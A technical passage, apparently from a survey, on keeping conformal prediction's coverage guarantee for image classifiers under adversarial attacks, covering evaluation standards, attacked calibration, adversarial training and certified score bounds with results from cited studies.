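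Their own method adds noise to each input only once, and its guarantee is an average over that noise. If the noise were fixed in advance, an attacker could search for a change to the input that counters it and breaks coverage. The test should therefore treat noise as the deployed system does. If the system draws new noise for every input, the tester should draw it after the attack is complete. If the system reuses the same noise, the tester should give that noise to the attacker.

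A test that reports coverage without set size can make a useless predictor look robust, because a predictor that returns every label has 100% coverage under any attack. When Hu and Su used APS on the kind of questions where the score 1 − p did badly, the sets contained an average of 4.0 of the 4 options, so they could hardly leave out the correct one. Coverage changed by only −3 to +6 points, depending on the model. Massena and colleagues tested an earlier smoothing-based method on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of just 0.02, and it reached 100% coverage by returning all 1,000 labels.

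Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, models trained in different ways all had coverage between 89% and 91.4% on clean CIFAR-100 images, but their average set sizes ranged from 8 to 74 labels.

Average set size can mislead too. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a predictor that returns a single label for half of all inputs and every label for the rest with one that always returns 100 labels. With 1,000 classes, the first has an average set size of about 500 and the second 100, but the first is more useful. They therefore also report the share of small sets. In one ImageNet test, their sets averaged 14 labels, and 43% had five or fewer. A report should also give the coverage of the small sets, because a predictor can easily produce small sets that omit the true label. It should include the share of empty sets as well, because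 they lower the average without telling the user anything.

**Overall coverage can hide failures on the attacked inputs.** An attacker need not attack every input. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who did not know the correct answers and attacked only the 10% of questions on which a combination of the four models was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. A deployer who monitored only overall coverage might not notice the attack. Coverage can also be uneven after a repair. After Li recalibrated to about 95% overall coverage, coverage of some rare types of traffic was still as low as 48%.

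### What should count as a pass

A test can refute a claim of robust coverage much more firmly than it can support one. If any attack within the budget brings coverage below the target by more than sampling error, the predictor does not have robust coverage at that level. If none of the attacks tested does so, a stronger attack within the same budget still might.

A reasonable standard for a pass has four parts:

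- Coverage stays at the target, within a tolerance fixed in advance, when a point counts as covered only if its true label survives every attack in the test. The attacks should include PGD with many steps and several random starts, aimed at the true label's score and adapted to any randomness in the predictor.
- The sets are small enough for their intended use, on clean and on attacked inputs.
- Coverage also holds on the groups of inputs that an attacker would be most likely to choose.
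- There is evidence that the attacks work. They should cause a large loss of coverage on an undefended model, and more steps or restarts should no longer lower coverage on the model under test. Coverage should also collapse when the tester makes the budget very large, unless the sets contain nearly every label.

The choice of tolerance can decide whether a predictor passes. Qian and Xing accept coverage from 88% to 92% for a 90% target. By that rule, Gendler and colleagues' smoothed predictor would pass on ImageNet, with 88.12%, and fail on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 86.78% and 87.10%. If the test allowed only for sampling error, the predictor would fail on all three, as expected, because its threshold made no allowance for attacks.

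A predictor that meets all four conditions has still passed only against the attacks in the test. To claim coverage against every attack within the budget, the deployer needs a proven limit on the scores. Massena and colleagues' audit of a second held-out sample requires such a limit.

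## Calibrating on attacked inputs and training a more robust model

When an attack makes the calibrated threshold too low, the simplest repair is to attack the calibration data as well. The deployer alters each calibration image as an attacker would and computes the threshold from the scores of the altered images. This requires no change to the model and no proof about it.

Suppose an attack raises the true label's score by 0.20 on each of the 19 calibration images in the running example. The 18th smallest score rises from 0.65 to 0.85, so a label now enters the set if its probability is at least 0.15. If the same attack alters every test image, the test score is again equally likely to have any rank among the 20 attacked scores, and coverage returns to 90%.

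As with any higher threshold, the sets of unaltered images grow too, and the original cat image gets {cat, dog} instead of {cat}.

### When attacked calibration restores coverage

The rank argument holds again if the attacked calibration points and the attacked test point are exchangeable. They are exchangeable if the same procedure alters each point separately, with the same algorithm, budget and number of steps, against the same model. The procedure can use random starting points if the deployer and the attacker draw them in the same way. Bao, Dang and colleagues note in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* that coverage also holds if the attack alters only a random subset of the calibration and test points taken together.

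In practice the two procedures can easily differ. The deployer knows the true labels of the calibration images and can raise exactly those labels' scores, while an attacker may have to guess the label. An attacker may also choose the most vulnerable inputs instead of a random subset.

If the test attack raises scores less than the calibration attack did, coverage is above the target. In the example, the threshold of 0.85 is higher than all 19 clean calibration scores, so unaltered images have coverage well above 90%. But if the test attack raises every score by 0.40 instead of 0.20, only images with clean scores up to 0.45 stay covered, and coverage falls to about 75%.

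A deployer who could find the highest score in the perturbation ball for each calibration image would be safe against every attack within the budget. PGD can miss that score, so a better attack may still push scores above the threshold. This happened in Li's traffic experiments when the attacker searched for the worst change instead of choosing changes at random.

### When the strength of the attack is unknown

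Qian and Xing study a deployer who knows the type of attack but not its strength. The deployer attacks the calibration data with strength ε_cal, and the test inputs then arrive with an attack of strength ε_test. For small attacks, and leaving out sampling error, the shortfall in coverage is about

(ε_test − ε_cal) × ‖∇f‖ × g

where ‖∇f‖ is the model's sensitivity and g the density of the true label's probability at the cut-off, as before. This assumes that the gradient is about equally long for all inputs near the cut-off. Qian and Xing's own expression is twice as large under the same assumption, because their derivation adds the difference between the two strengths a second time.

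The shortfall is zero when the two attacks are equally strong and becomes a surplus when the calibration attack is stronger. For a fixed test attack, coverage should therefore rise with ε_cal.

The deployer can't hit 90% coverage exactly without knowing ε_test, so Qian and Xing suggest accepting a band, such as 87% to 93%, which they call a "user-specified tolerance band" in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version. If the tolerance is β on either side, coverage stays in the band as long as ε_test is within β / (‖∇f‖ × g) of ε_cal. (Their published range is half as wide, because of the same doubling.) A stronger calibration attack only moves this range of ε_test upwards, while a less sensitive model widens it.

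They tested this with a ResNet and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The calibration attacks had an ℓ∞ strength of 8/255 or 16/255, and the test attacks ranged from 6/255 weaker to 6/255 stronger. Here are some of their results with a 90% target.

| Model and data | Calibration attack | Coverage, weakest to strongest test attack | Test attacks with coverage of 87–93% | Set size when strengths match |
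|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 93.0% to 85.2% | 2/255 to 11/255 | 8.0 of 10 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 16/255 | 93.1% to 86.0% | 11/255 to 20/255 | 8.6 of 10 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 8/255 | 96.8% to 81.2% | 7/255 to 10/255 | 78 of 100 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, adversarial training at 8/255 | 8/255 | 93.8% to 88.2% | 4/255 to 14/255 | 49 of 100 |

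Doubling the calibration strength for the transformer moved the range up by about 9/255 and barely changed its length, as the theory predicts. The range may extend below 2/255, the weakest attack tested. Adversarial training made the ResNet less sensitive, and its range grew from 7–10 to at least 4–14. The set sizes in the last column matter more to a user, though, because the ordinary transformer kept its coverage with sets of eight labels out of ten.

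Some of the other results contradict the theory. Qian and Xing also trained transformers on stronger attacks, and these models had lower coverage under weak test attacks than under strong ones. A CIFAR-10 transformer trained at 12/255 and calibrated at 8/255 performs very well when the test attack is also 8/255, with 90% coverage and 1.1 labels per set, but coverage falls to 71% when the test attack is only 2/255. For the transformer trained at 16/255, increasing the calibration attack from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced coverage under a 10/255 test attack from 92% to 87%, when coverage should have risen.

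The likely cause is that Qian and Xing trained, calibrated and tested with a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of each change, so the altered image contains a trace of the label, which a model trained on such images can learn to recognise. A weaker attack leaves a fainter trace. Whatever the cause, calibrating on a stronger attack is not always the cautious choice. A deployer should also check coverage under weaker attacks and with no attack.

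The theory also drops all terms beyond the first order in the attack strength, which is hard to justify at 16/255. Its proofs use the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments use ℓ∞. The measured ranges apply only to single-step attacks.

### When the attack comes from a known list

In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Luo, Bao and colleagues consider a deployer who knows which attacks are possible but not which one the attacker will choose. The attacker can use FGSM, PGD, SPSA or the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), or not attack at all. SPSA estimates the gradient by querying the model on randomly altered inputs, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights. CW searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

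The deployer runs every attack on the calibration data, computes a separate threshold for each, and keeps the largest. This threshold gives at least 90% coverage against each of the attacks, because each attack's own threshold gives 90% coverage against it and raising a threshold can only add labels to the sets.

This protects against each attack on the list, but not against an attacker who chooses among them for each image. Suppose attack A removes the true label from the prediction sets of 10% of images, and attack B removes it from those of a different 10%. Coverage is 90% under either attack. An attacker who tries both on every image and keeps the more damaging result reduces coverage to 80%. To prevent this, the deployer can calibrate on the highest score that any listed attack produces for each calibration image. The threshold will be at least as high as before.

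Luo and colleagues also give the deployer a choice of models, each trained on images altered by one of the attacks. They treat the choice as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to make the prediction sets larger and the deployer tries to make them smaller. The deployer measures the average set size for each combination of model and attack, then uses these averages to compute the best strategy, which may be to choose a model at random with certain probabilities.

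Their results on OrganAMNIST, a dataset of small abdominal CT images in 11 classes, illustrate such a game. The results are average prediction set sizes with the APS score, using the largest threshold over the list.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 5.01 |
| Trained on FGSM | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
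| Trained on PGD | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| Trained on SPSA | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.34 |

If the defender uses the FGSM-trained model, the attacker can do no better than PGD, which gives prediction sets averaging 1.47 labels, and the defender can do no better against PGD than that same model. Neither player gains by switching, so the defender has no reason to randomise. Luo and colleagues report that the best strategy is often a single robust model, and that it beats choosing among the models with equal probability. However, the three attack-trained models differ only slightly, and repeating the experiment might rank them differently.

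The first row shows how much larger a fragile model's prediction sets become when the deployer prepares for a whole list of attacks. When the deployer knew that nobody would attack, the model trained on clean images produced 1.27 labels per set. With a threshold high enough for every attack on the list, it produced 5.01 on the same unaltered images, and coverage was 99.7%, higher than necessary. The PGD-trained model produced 1.24 in both cases.

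The small prediction sets of the attack-trained models may be too optimistic. In the formal description of the game, the attacker computes every alteration against the model trained on clean images, even when the defender uses another model. An attacker with access to the deployed model could probably do more damage. The guarantee also does not cover attacks missing from the list, such as PGD with a larger budget.

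### Covering most perturbations

A deployer who has no list of attacks could instead ask for protection against most changes in the perturbation ball. *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines this goal by drawing the perturbation at random from a known distribution, independently of the image. Coverage is then averaged over images and perturbations together, rather than measured under the worst perturbation of each image.

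Their algorithm takes a quantile of quantiles. For a 90% target, the deployer chooses two levels that multiply to 90%, such as 95% for the images and 94.7% for the perturbations, and proceeds as follows.

1. Add many random perturbations to each calibration image and compute the true label's score for every altered copy.
2. For each image, find the value that 94.7% of its scores do not exceed.
3. Sort these values, one per image, and take the ⌈(n+1) × 0.95⌉-th smallest as the threshold.

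For a new image, there is then a 95% chance that the true label stays in the set under at least 94.7% of perturbations. Multiplying the two percentages gives at least 90% coverage overall, apart from the error in estimating the step 2 value from a limited number of copies.

The deployer could get the same average coverage more simply by adding one random perturbation to each calibration image and running the standard procedure, because the noisy calibration and test images are exchangeable. But this simpler method allows some images to lose coverage under half of all perturbations, as long as higher coverage on other images maintains the average. The two-level method, which takes a quantile of quantiles, limits the share of such images to about 5%.

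Raising the level for perturbations to 100% and lowering the level for images to 90% would give worst-case coverage in theory. In practice, the algorithm would use the highest score among the random copies, which can be far below the highest score in the ball.

If the score is linear, an attacker who moves an image of d numbers a distance r along the gradient changes the score by r times the gradient's length. A random step of the same ℓ2 length typically changes it by 1/√d as much, or about 1/55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image. A random step with even half the effect of the best attack would be a 28-standard-deviation event, so covering 99.9% of random perturbations is almost no evidence of coverage under the perturbation an attacker would choose. Real networks are not linear, but randomly perturbed copies of an image are similarly unlikely to move in the harmful directions.

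Ghosh and colleagues allow for some difference between the perturbations in calibration and those in use. If the two distributions differ by at most d, the deployer raises the level for perturbations by d. In the example above, that level can rise by at most about 5 percentage points, to 100%. If an attacker always picks the single worst perturbation, the resulting distribution differs from random noise by far more than that.

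In their experiments, standard conformal prediction missed the 90% target even under random perturbations, so noise alone can harm an ordinary network. They also compared their quantile-of-quantiles method with Gendler and colleagues' robust method, which is designed for worst-case coverage. With the APS score, the worst-case method's sets averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. The quantile-of-quantiles sets were about 20 labels smaller on average because the method has a weaker coverage goal.

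Ghosh and colleagues also tested a version of their method on images altered by a PGD attack, using networks trained on noisy images. Coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the target, and the prediction sets for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were more than 10 labels smaller than the worst-case method's. This is a good result against one attack, but the probabilistic guarantee does not cover it.

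The method suits disturbances that no attacker chooses, such as sensor noise. It works with any score, needs no proven limit on it, and adds no computation when the system is in use.

### A fragile model turns lost coverage into large sets

When Gendler and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, coverage fell to around 30%. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Coverage remained high, but the prediction sets grew to nearly all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the same models' sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels, respectively.

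The two results differ because Liu and colleagues applied the same attack to both the calibration and test images. They attribute this setting to Gendler and colleagues, who actually calibrated on clean images. In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues name the assumption of a known attack as a limitation.

The sets become so large because the attacked calibration images raise the threshold. Suppose the attack leaves the true label with a probability below 0.001 on more than a tenth of these images. The threshold then has to be at least 0.999, so every label with a probability above 0.001 enters the set.

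Lost coverage and oversized sets both result from the same weakness in the model, and the choice of calibration data determines which one the user sees. Large sets are usually the safer failure, because the user can see that the prediction is uncertain and ask a person instead. But an attacker who wants to make the system useless succeeds either way, and after recalibration the sets can be too large even when nobody attacks, as happened with the model trained on clean CT images.

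### Training on attacked images

To get small sets and coverage together, the deployer has to change what the model does under attack. Adversarial training does this by repeating two steps. For each batch of training images, PGD searches the perturbation ball for altered versions with a high loss under the current weights. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

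E[ max over x′ in B(X) of L(θ, x′, Y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. PGD only approximates the maximum, so training doesn't prove that the model is robust.

Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training and two refinements of it, TRADES and MART. TRADES also penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and the altered image. MART gives more weight to training images that the model gets wrong. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The datasets included the CIFAR datasets, Caltech-256 (257 classes of objects) and CUB-200 (200 species of birds). All the prediction sets below use the APS score and a 90% coverage target.

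| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: accuracy, attacked | 47.8% | 24.9% | 43.4% | 23.3% |
| Adversarial training: set size | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES: accuracy, attacked | 50.5% | 26.3% | 43.7% | 22.3% |
| TRADES: set size | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART: accuracy, attacked | 48.7% | 27.4% | 44.6% | 24.0% |
| MART: set size | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |

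The sets are informative again, with 14 labels out of 100 instead of nearly all of them, but they are still about six times as large as the ordinary model's sets on clean images.

Models with higher accuracy under attack did not consistently have smaller prediction sets. On all four datasets, MART was more accurate than plain adversarial training but had larger sets. Accuracy depends only on whether the true label ranks first, while set size also depends on how far down the true label falls when it isn't first and how evenly the model spreads its probability. Liu and colleagues write that MART and TRADES both often lead to larger sets, but in this table TRADES does so only on CUB-200.

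Set size also depends on the attack. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, sets averaged 14.3 labels under AutoAttack but 23.8 under PGD with 100 steps. On Caltech-256, the averages were 23.7 and 43.2. AutoAttack is designed to change the top label and is better at it, while PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has already made a mistake. A deployer who reports set sizes only under AutoAttack will probably understate how large the sets can get.

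Qian and Xing argue that adversarial training shrinks the sets because it keeps more probability on the true label under attack, which leaves less for the wrong labels and allows a lower threshold. (Their theorem contains two sign errors, which cancel out.) With calibration and test attacks both at 8/255, the average set for their CIFAR-10 transformer fell from 8.0 labels to 4.4 after adversarial training at 4/255, and to 2.7 after training at 8/255. The ResNet's average set fell from 7.0 labels to about 4.7 and 4.6, respectively.

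Adversarial training did not help everywhere. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, training the transformer at 8/255 increased the average prediction set from 160 labels to 178. The training helps only if the model learns to classify the attacked images.

### Training for small sets

Ordinary adversarial training is not designed to produce small prediction sets, so Liu and colleagues changed the loss in two ways. They call the result uncertainty-reducing adversarial training.

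One change to training adds a penalty on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. The penalty pushes the model to concentrate its probability on fewer labels.

The other change gives more weight to training images on which the true label ranks near the top but not first. Images that the model already classifies correctly need little further training, and those with the true label far down the ranking may be too hard to correct. The weight is 1 plus the density of a Beta distribution, evaluated at the true label's rank after rescaling the rank to lie between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues prove that a loss weighted this way is an upper bound on the expected set size. This supports the weighting but does not establish how small the sets will be.

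Compared with plain adversarial training, the best variant for each dataset reduced the average set size from 2.54 to 2.45 labels on CIFAR-10, from 14.29 to 11.61 on CIFAR-100, from 23.73 to 18.54 on Caltech-256, and from 17.75 to 16.47 on CUB-200. Coverage in the original tests was somewhat above 90% and fell by about half a point to one point, which accounts for part of the reduction. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods at equal coverage, over a range of levels on three datasets, their variants still had smaller sets.

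Two control experiments support the reasoning behind the method. Giving the most weight to the hardest images made the sets larger, from 23.8 to 27.2 labels on CIFAR-100 under PGD. Label smoothing, which trains the model to spread its probability more evenly, also made the sets larger, raising the average on Caltech-256 from 43.2 to 46.4 labels.

The new training lowers top-label accuracy, so it is a poor choice for a deployer who also uses the model without the conformal wrapper. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 was also small when the attacker tried to maximise entropy instead of the loss. The sets averaged 23.8 labels with plain adversarial training and between 21.8 and 22.9 with the new variants.

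Bao and colleagues went further and designed an attack on the set size itself, called OPSA. An attacker who knew the threshold could simply push as many labels as possible below it. OPSA works without the threshold. It maximises

Σ over labels k of σ( (f_k(x′) − f_y(x′)) / T )

where f_k is the model's output for label k, f_y is its output for the true label, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. When T is small, each label that the model ranks above the true one adds about 1 to the sum, and each label below it adds about 0. The attack therefore pushes the true label as far down the ranking as it can. Any prediction set that still contains the true label must then also contain all the labels above it, whatever the threshold.

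The matching defence trains the model on images altered by OPSA. It splits each batch in two, computes a conformal threshold on one half, and updates the weights on the other half to keep the true label in the prediction set and the wrong labels out. This imitates how the deployer will use the model.

Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and the test images, so coverage was close to 90% throughout and only the set sizes differed. The ℓ∞ budget was again 8/255.

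| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD (40 steps) | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, PGD (40 steps) | CIFAR-100, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.07 | 7.29 | 64.95 | 65.56 |
| PGD | 4.47 | 4.50 | 38.22 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 3.97 | 4.02 | 32.04 | 32.30 |
| MART | 5.19 | 5.40 | 35.14 | 35.38 |
| OPSA | 3.24 | 3.11 | 33.74 | 32.07 |

OPSA produced the largest sets against the first four models, but only by a few per cent. PGD was nearly as effective because lowering the true label's probability usually lowers its rank too. Against the models trained on OPSA, PGD was the stronger attack, so a tester should run both.

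Training on OPSA gave clearly smaller sets on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was level with TRADES under OPSA and slightly worse under PGD. Training on the single-step FGSM was the weakest method in the table. Its average CIFAR-10 set contained about seven of the ten labels under attack, compared with two on unaltered images.

These sizes are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used a different score and a larger network already adversarially trained on other data. In both studies, though, even the best models needed sets of ten or more labels on CIFAR-100 to keep 90% coverage under attack. That coverage holds only because the calibration attack matched the test attack. Better training makes the model less sensitive to a mismatch, but it does not replace a proven limit on the scores.

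## Restoring the guarantee by bounding the worst-case score

Calibrating on attacked images fails when an attacker finds a higher score than the deployer's own attack did. Certified methods instead, as Li notes, keep the inputs to the score and bound how far an attacker can shift it within the perturbation budget. If the deployer allows for that maximum shift, coverage holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The bound can come from averaging over random noise or from analysing the network itself.

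### What robust coverage means

A predictor has robust coverage if its worst-case coverage is at least 1 − α. With X, Y and B(X) as before, and C(x′) for the prediction set of an input x′, the condition is

P( Y ∈ C(x′) for every x′ in B(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability is over the calibration data and the clean test point. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use this form.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) requires 90% coverage of X + δ for every perturbation δ within the budget, with "for every" outside the probability. Read literally, this protects only against a δ that the attacker fixes in advance and adds to every image. As with a known list of attacks, it would allow an attacker who picks the most damaging δ for each image to push coverage below 90%. The paper's proofs do establish the stronger statement, which has "for every" inside the probability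 and so covers this attacker too.

### Raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues add the M from their lower limit for standard coverage to the standard threshold t, so a label enters the set if its score is at most t + M.

1. By the usual rank argument, the true label's score on the clean image is at most t with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever that happens, its score on any altered version is at most t + M, so the label enters the set.

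The mistake in their lower limit does not arise here because the rank that sets t depends only on n and α, not on the calibration scores.

Two models can have the same 19 calibration scores and therefore the same standard threshold of 0.65. For the fragile model, M is 0.40, so the threshold rises to 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05. The score 1 − p never exceeds 1, so every prediction set contains every label.

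For the sturdier model, M is 0.10 and the threshold becomes 0.75, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose an attack on the cat image leaves the probabilities at 0.62 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.05 for fox. The scores are 0.38, 0.67 and 0.95, so the set is {cat, dog}, which contains the true label and rules out fox. The guarantee holds for both models, but only the sturdier model's prediction sets are informative.

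With a standard threshold t of 0.65, the prediction set includes every label if M is 0.35 or more. A smaller M also limits how far an attacker can enlarge the set. If the budget is a distance, the clean image is within the budget of the altered one, so an attack can't lower any score by more than M either. An attacker can therefore add a label only if its clean score is at most t + 2M, which is 0.85 for the sturdier model. Fox has a clean score of 0.95, so no attack within the budget can add it.

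Raising the threshold also works when there is no attacker. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies it to control systems, where changing the controller's policy changes the scores. (CBF and CLF stand for control barrier function and control Lyapunov function, which certify that a system stays safe and stable.) M may depend on the calibration data, because step 2 holds for any valid bound. The paper's method also uses a higher rank, so that coverage holds with a chosen confidence for the particular calibration set in use, not just on average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the deployer would add M to the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

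### Bounds for individual inputs

M has to hold for the most fragile input, so a few fragile images can raise the threshold for every image. A deployer who can bound each input's scores separately, at test time or at calibration time, can avoid this.

**Test-time bounds.** The deployer keeps the standard threshold t. For each new input x′, which may have been altered, they compute a lower bound on each label's score over all inputs within the attack budget of x′, and include the label in the set if its bound is at most t. These inputs include the clean image X, so the true label's bound is no higher than its clean score. The clean score is at most t with probability at least 1 − α, so the set contains the true label with at least that probability.

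The same argument applies to every other label. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, the attacked image's set therefore contains every label in the clean image's standard set, though an attacker can still add others.

At calibration time, the deployer computes an upper bound on the true label's score over the whole perturbation ball for each calibration point. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these upper bounds. At test time, the deployer compares ordinary scores with this threshold.

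1. Let S* be the highest score that the true label of the clean test image can reach within its ball. Each calibration image has such a highest score too. These n + 1 values are exchangeable, because the same function produces each one from an image and its label.
2. By the rank argument, S* is within a threshold set on the exact highest scores of the calibration images with probability at least 1 − α. Using upper bounds in their place can only raise the threshold.
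3. Whatever alteration the attacker chooses, the true label's score is at most S*, so the label enters the set.

An upper bound on S*, the highest score in the ball, is enough to restore the guarantee. The procedure is the same as calibrating on attacked images, except that it replaces the score PGD finds, which is at or below S*, with a bound that is at or above S*. If the deployer has time for only a rough bound on some images, the prediction sets may grow, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

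When the only available bound is a single M for all inputs, Massena and colleagues note that the two versions give the same result. Adding M to every calibration score raises the threshold by M, which puts the same labels in the prediction set as subtracting M from every test score.

The test-time and calibration-time versions can give different sets when each image has its own bound. Suppose two attacked images both get the probabilities 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05, so dog scores 0.67 on each. The model is very stable around the first image, where dog's score can't fall below 0.66, but around the second it can fall to 0.57. With test-time bounds and t = 0.65, dog stays out of the first image's set but enters the second's. With calibration-time bounds, both images get the same set because their ordinary scores are equal. The calibration-time version also allows an attacker to remove the true label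 from the sets of unusually fragile images, as long as this happens for at most 10% of images on average.

Both versions extend to numerical predictions. Jeary and colleagues start from a model that outputs a lower and an upper estimate, which the standard method widens by t on each side. At test time, they replace the lower estimate with the lowest value it could take within the budget and the upper estimate with the highest, and then widen the interval by t as usual.

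The calibration-time version also extends to losses other than a missed label, as long as a more cautious setting never increases the loss. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the general rule. For losses between 0 and 1, the deployer adds up the worst-case losses of the n calibration points and chooses the least cautious setting at which

(sum of worst-case losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

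With 19 points and α = 0.1, the sum can be at most 1. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the rule allows one miss in 19, which again gives the 18th smallest upper bound.

### Searching backwards from the altered input

An attacker starts from the clean input and searches for an altered one. With test-time bounds, the deployer starts from the altered input and needs a bound that covers the unseen clean one. The direction doesn't matter for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, because if the altered image is within 0.5 of the clean one, the clean image is also within 0.5 of the altered one.

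If the attacker's budget limits additions and deletions separately, the deployer has to swap the two limits when searching for possible clean inputs, or the guarantee fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider inputs made of zeros and ones, where an attacker may add and delete limited numbers of ones. Suppose the attacker may add two ones but delete none, and changes the clean record 11000000 to 11110000. If the deployer searches with the attacker's own budget, they try adding up to two more ones and never reach the clean record. They reach it if they try deleting up to two ones instead.

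Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call the correct search region the inverted ball, which contains every x for which the received input x′ lies in B(x). Calibration-time bounds use the ordinary ball, because the deployer has the clean calibration inputs.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the example of text, where the inverse of inserting tokens (words or parts of words) is deleting them, and deletions can be much easier to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker can insert two words into a 20-word message in more than 500 billion ways, and bounds computed at calibration time would have to cover them all. The deployer who receives the 22-word message has at most 254 candidates for the original, counting the message itself and every version with one or two words deleted. They can run the model on every candidate and take each label's lowest score, which is an exact bound.

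### What the two versions cost

Bounding scores at test time requires a bound for every label of every test input, while bounding them at calibration time requires only one per calibration point, for the true label. With 1,000 labels, 1,000 calibration points and a million test inputs, the test-time approach requires a billion bounds and the calibration-time approach a thousand. Some algorithms narrow this gap by bounding all the labels of an input together. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski need only one bound in total, because they average scores over noise, and the bound on an averaged score depends on its value and not on the image.

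Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both versions on CIFAR-10, with 204 calibration images and only 100 test images. Computing the bounds at test time took 3.1 seconds in total, while computing them at calibration time took 0.9 seconds. The difference grows with each additional test image.

Bounds can take much longer to compute than that. Jeary and colleagues computed theirs with a verifier, an algorithm that finds guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, which took about 7 seconds per image for their CIFAR-100 model. Each user would have to wait that long for a prediction if the bounds were computed at test time. Computing them for the 4,500 calibration images instead would take about nine hours, but only once.

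In exchange, test-time bounds let the deployer change the perturbation budget from one input to the next, whereas calibration-time bounds must all be recomputed whenever the budget changes.

Jeary and colleagues also compared set sizes. They used a 90% coverage target and attacked the test images with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
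|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: coverage | 87.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Standard: set size | 1.7 of 10 | 6.7 of 100 | 38.2 of 200 |
| Test-time bounds: coverage | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Test-time bounds: set size | 4.5 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Calibration-time bounds: coverage | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| Calibration-time bounds: set size | 5.0 | 23.7 | 77.8 |

Test-time bounds gave slightly smaller sets on all three datasets, but Zargarbashi and colleagues, whose bounds come from random noise, got smaller sets with calibration-time bounds. A deployer with many users and a fixed budget will usually do better with calibration-time bounds, because they cost much less to run and the set sizes differ little.

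### Why clean inputs are over-covered

A robust predictor allows for the possibility that any input has been altered. This allowance is unnecessary on clean inputs, so coverage on them is above the target. With threshold raising, the surplus is the probability that the true label's clean score lies between t and t + M, since the standard set misses such labels and the raised threshold includes them.

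For the sturdier model in the example, the raised threshold of 0.75 lies between the 18th and 19th calibration scores, which correspond to 90% and 95% coverage. The fragile model has 100% coverage. The surplus coverage disappears only if an attacker raises the scores near the threshold by the full M.

Standard conformal prediction exceeds its target coverage by at most 1/(n+1), but this limit relies on exchangeability. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker may alter each input differently, which can break exchangeability. Their guarantee therefore gives only a lower bound on coverage, with no useful upper limit on the surplus.

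Loose bounds add to the surplus coverage. In Jeary and colleagues' experiment, PGD lowered the coverage of standard conformal prediction by only one or two points, yet both robust versions exceeded the target by 6 to 10 points even under attack. The robust prediction sets were about two to three and a half times as large as the standard ones. Loose bounds probably account for much of this, though PGD may also have missed worse alterations.

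Gendler and colleagues suggest avoiding the surplus by using a detector, so that inputs that look altered get the robust set and all others get the standard one. But an attacker who gets past the detector faces only the standard threshold, so the coverage guarantee would depend on how reliably the detector catches altered inputs.

### Why methods for general distribution shift fit poorly

Statisticians have also developed conformal methods for data that change between calibration and use. Gendler and colleagues discuss three kinds of these methods, none designed for attacks.

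Reweighting, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the test inputs. It assumes that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. An attacker can change that relation by using the true label to choose the alteration. The weights also depend on how likely each input is under the attack, which the deployer has no data to estimate.

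Online adjustment (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) raises or lowers the threshold as each true label arrives, so that the long-run error rate meets the target. It needs the true labels soon after each prediction, and it reacts only after errors have occurred. An attacker who targets only the few inputs that matter most can do harm without changing the long-run error rate much.

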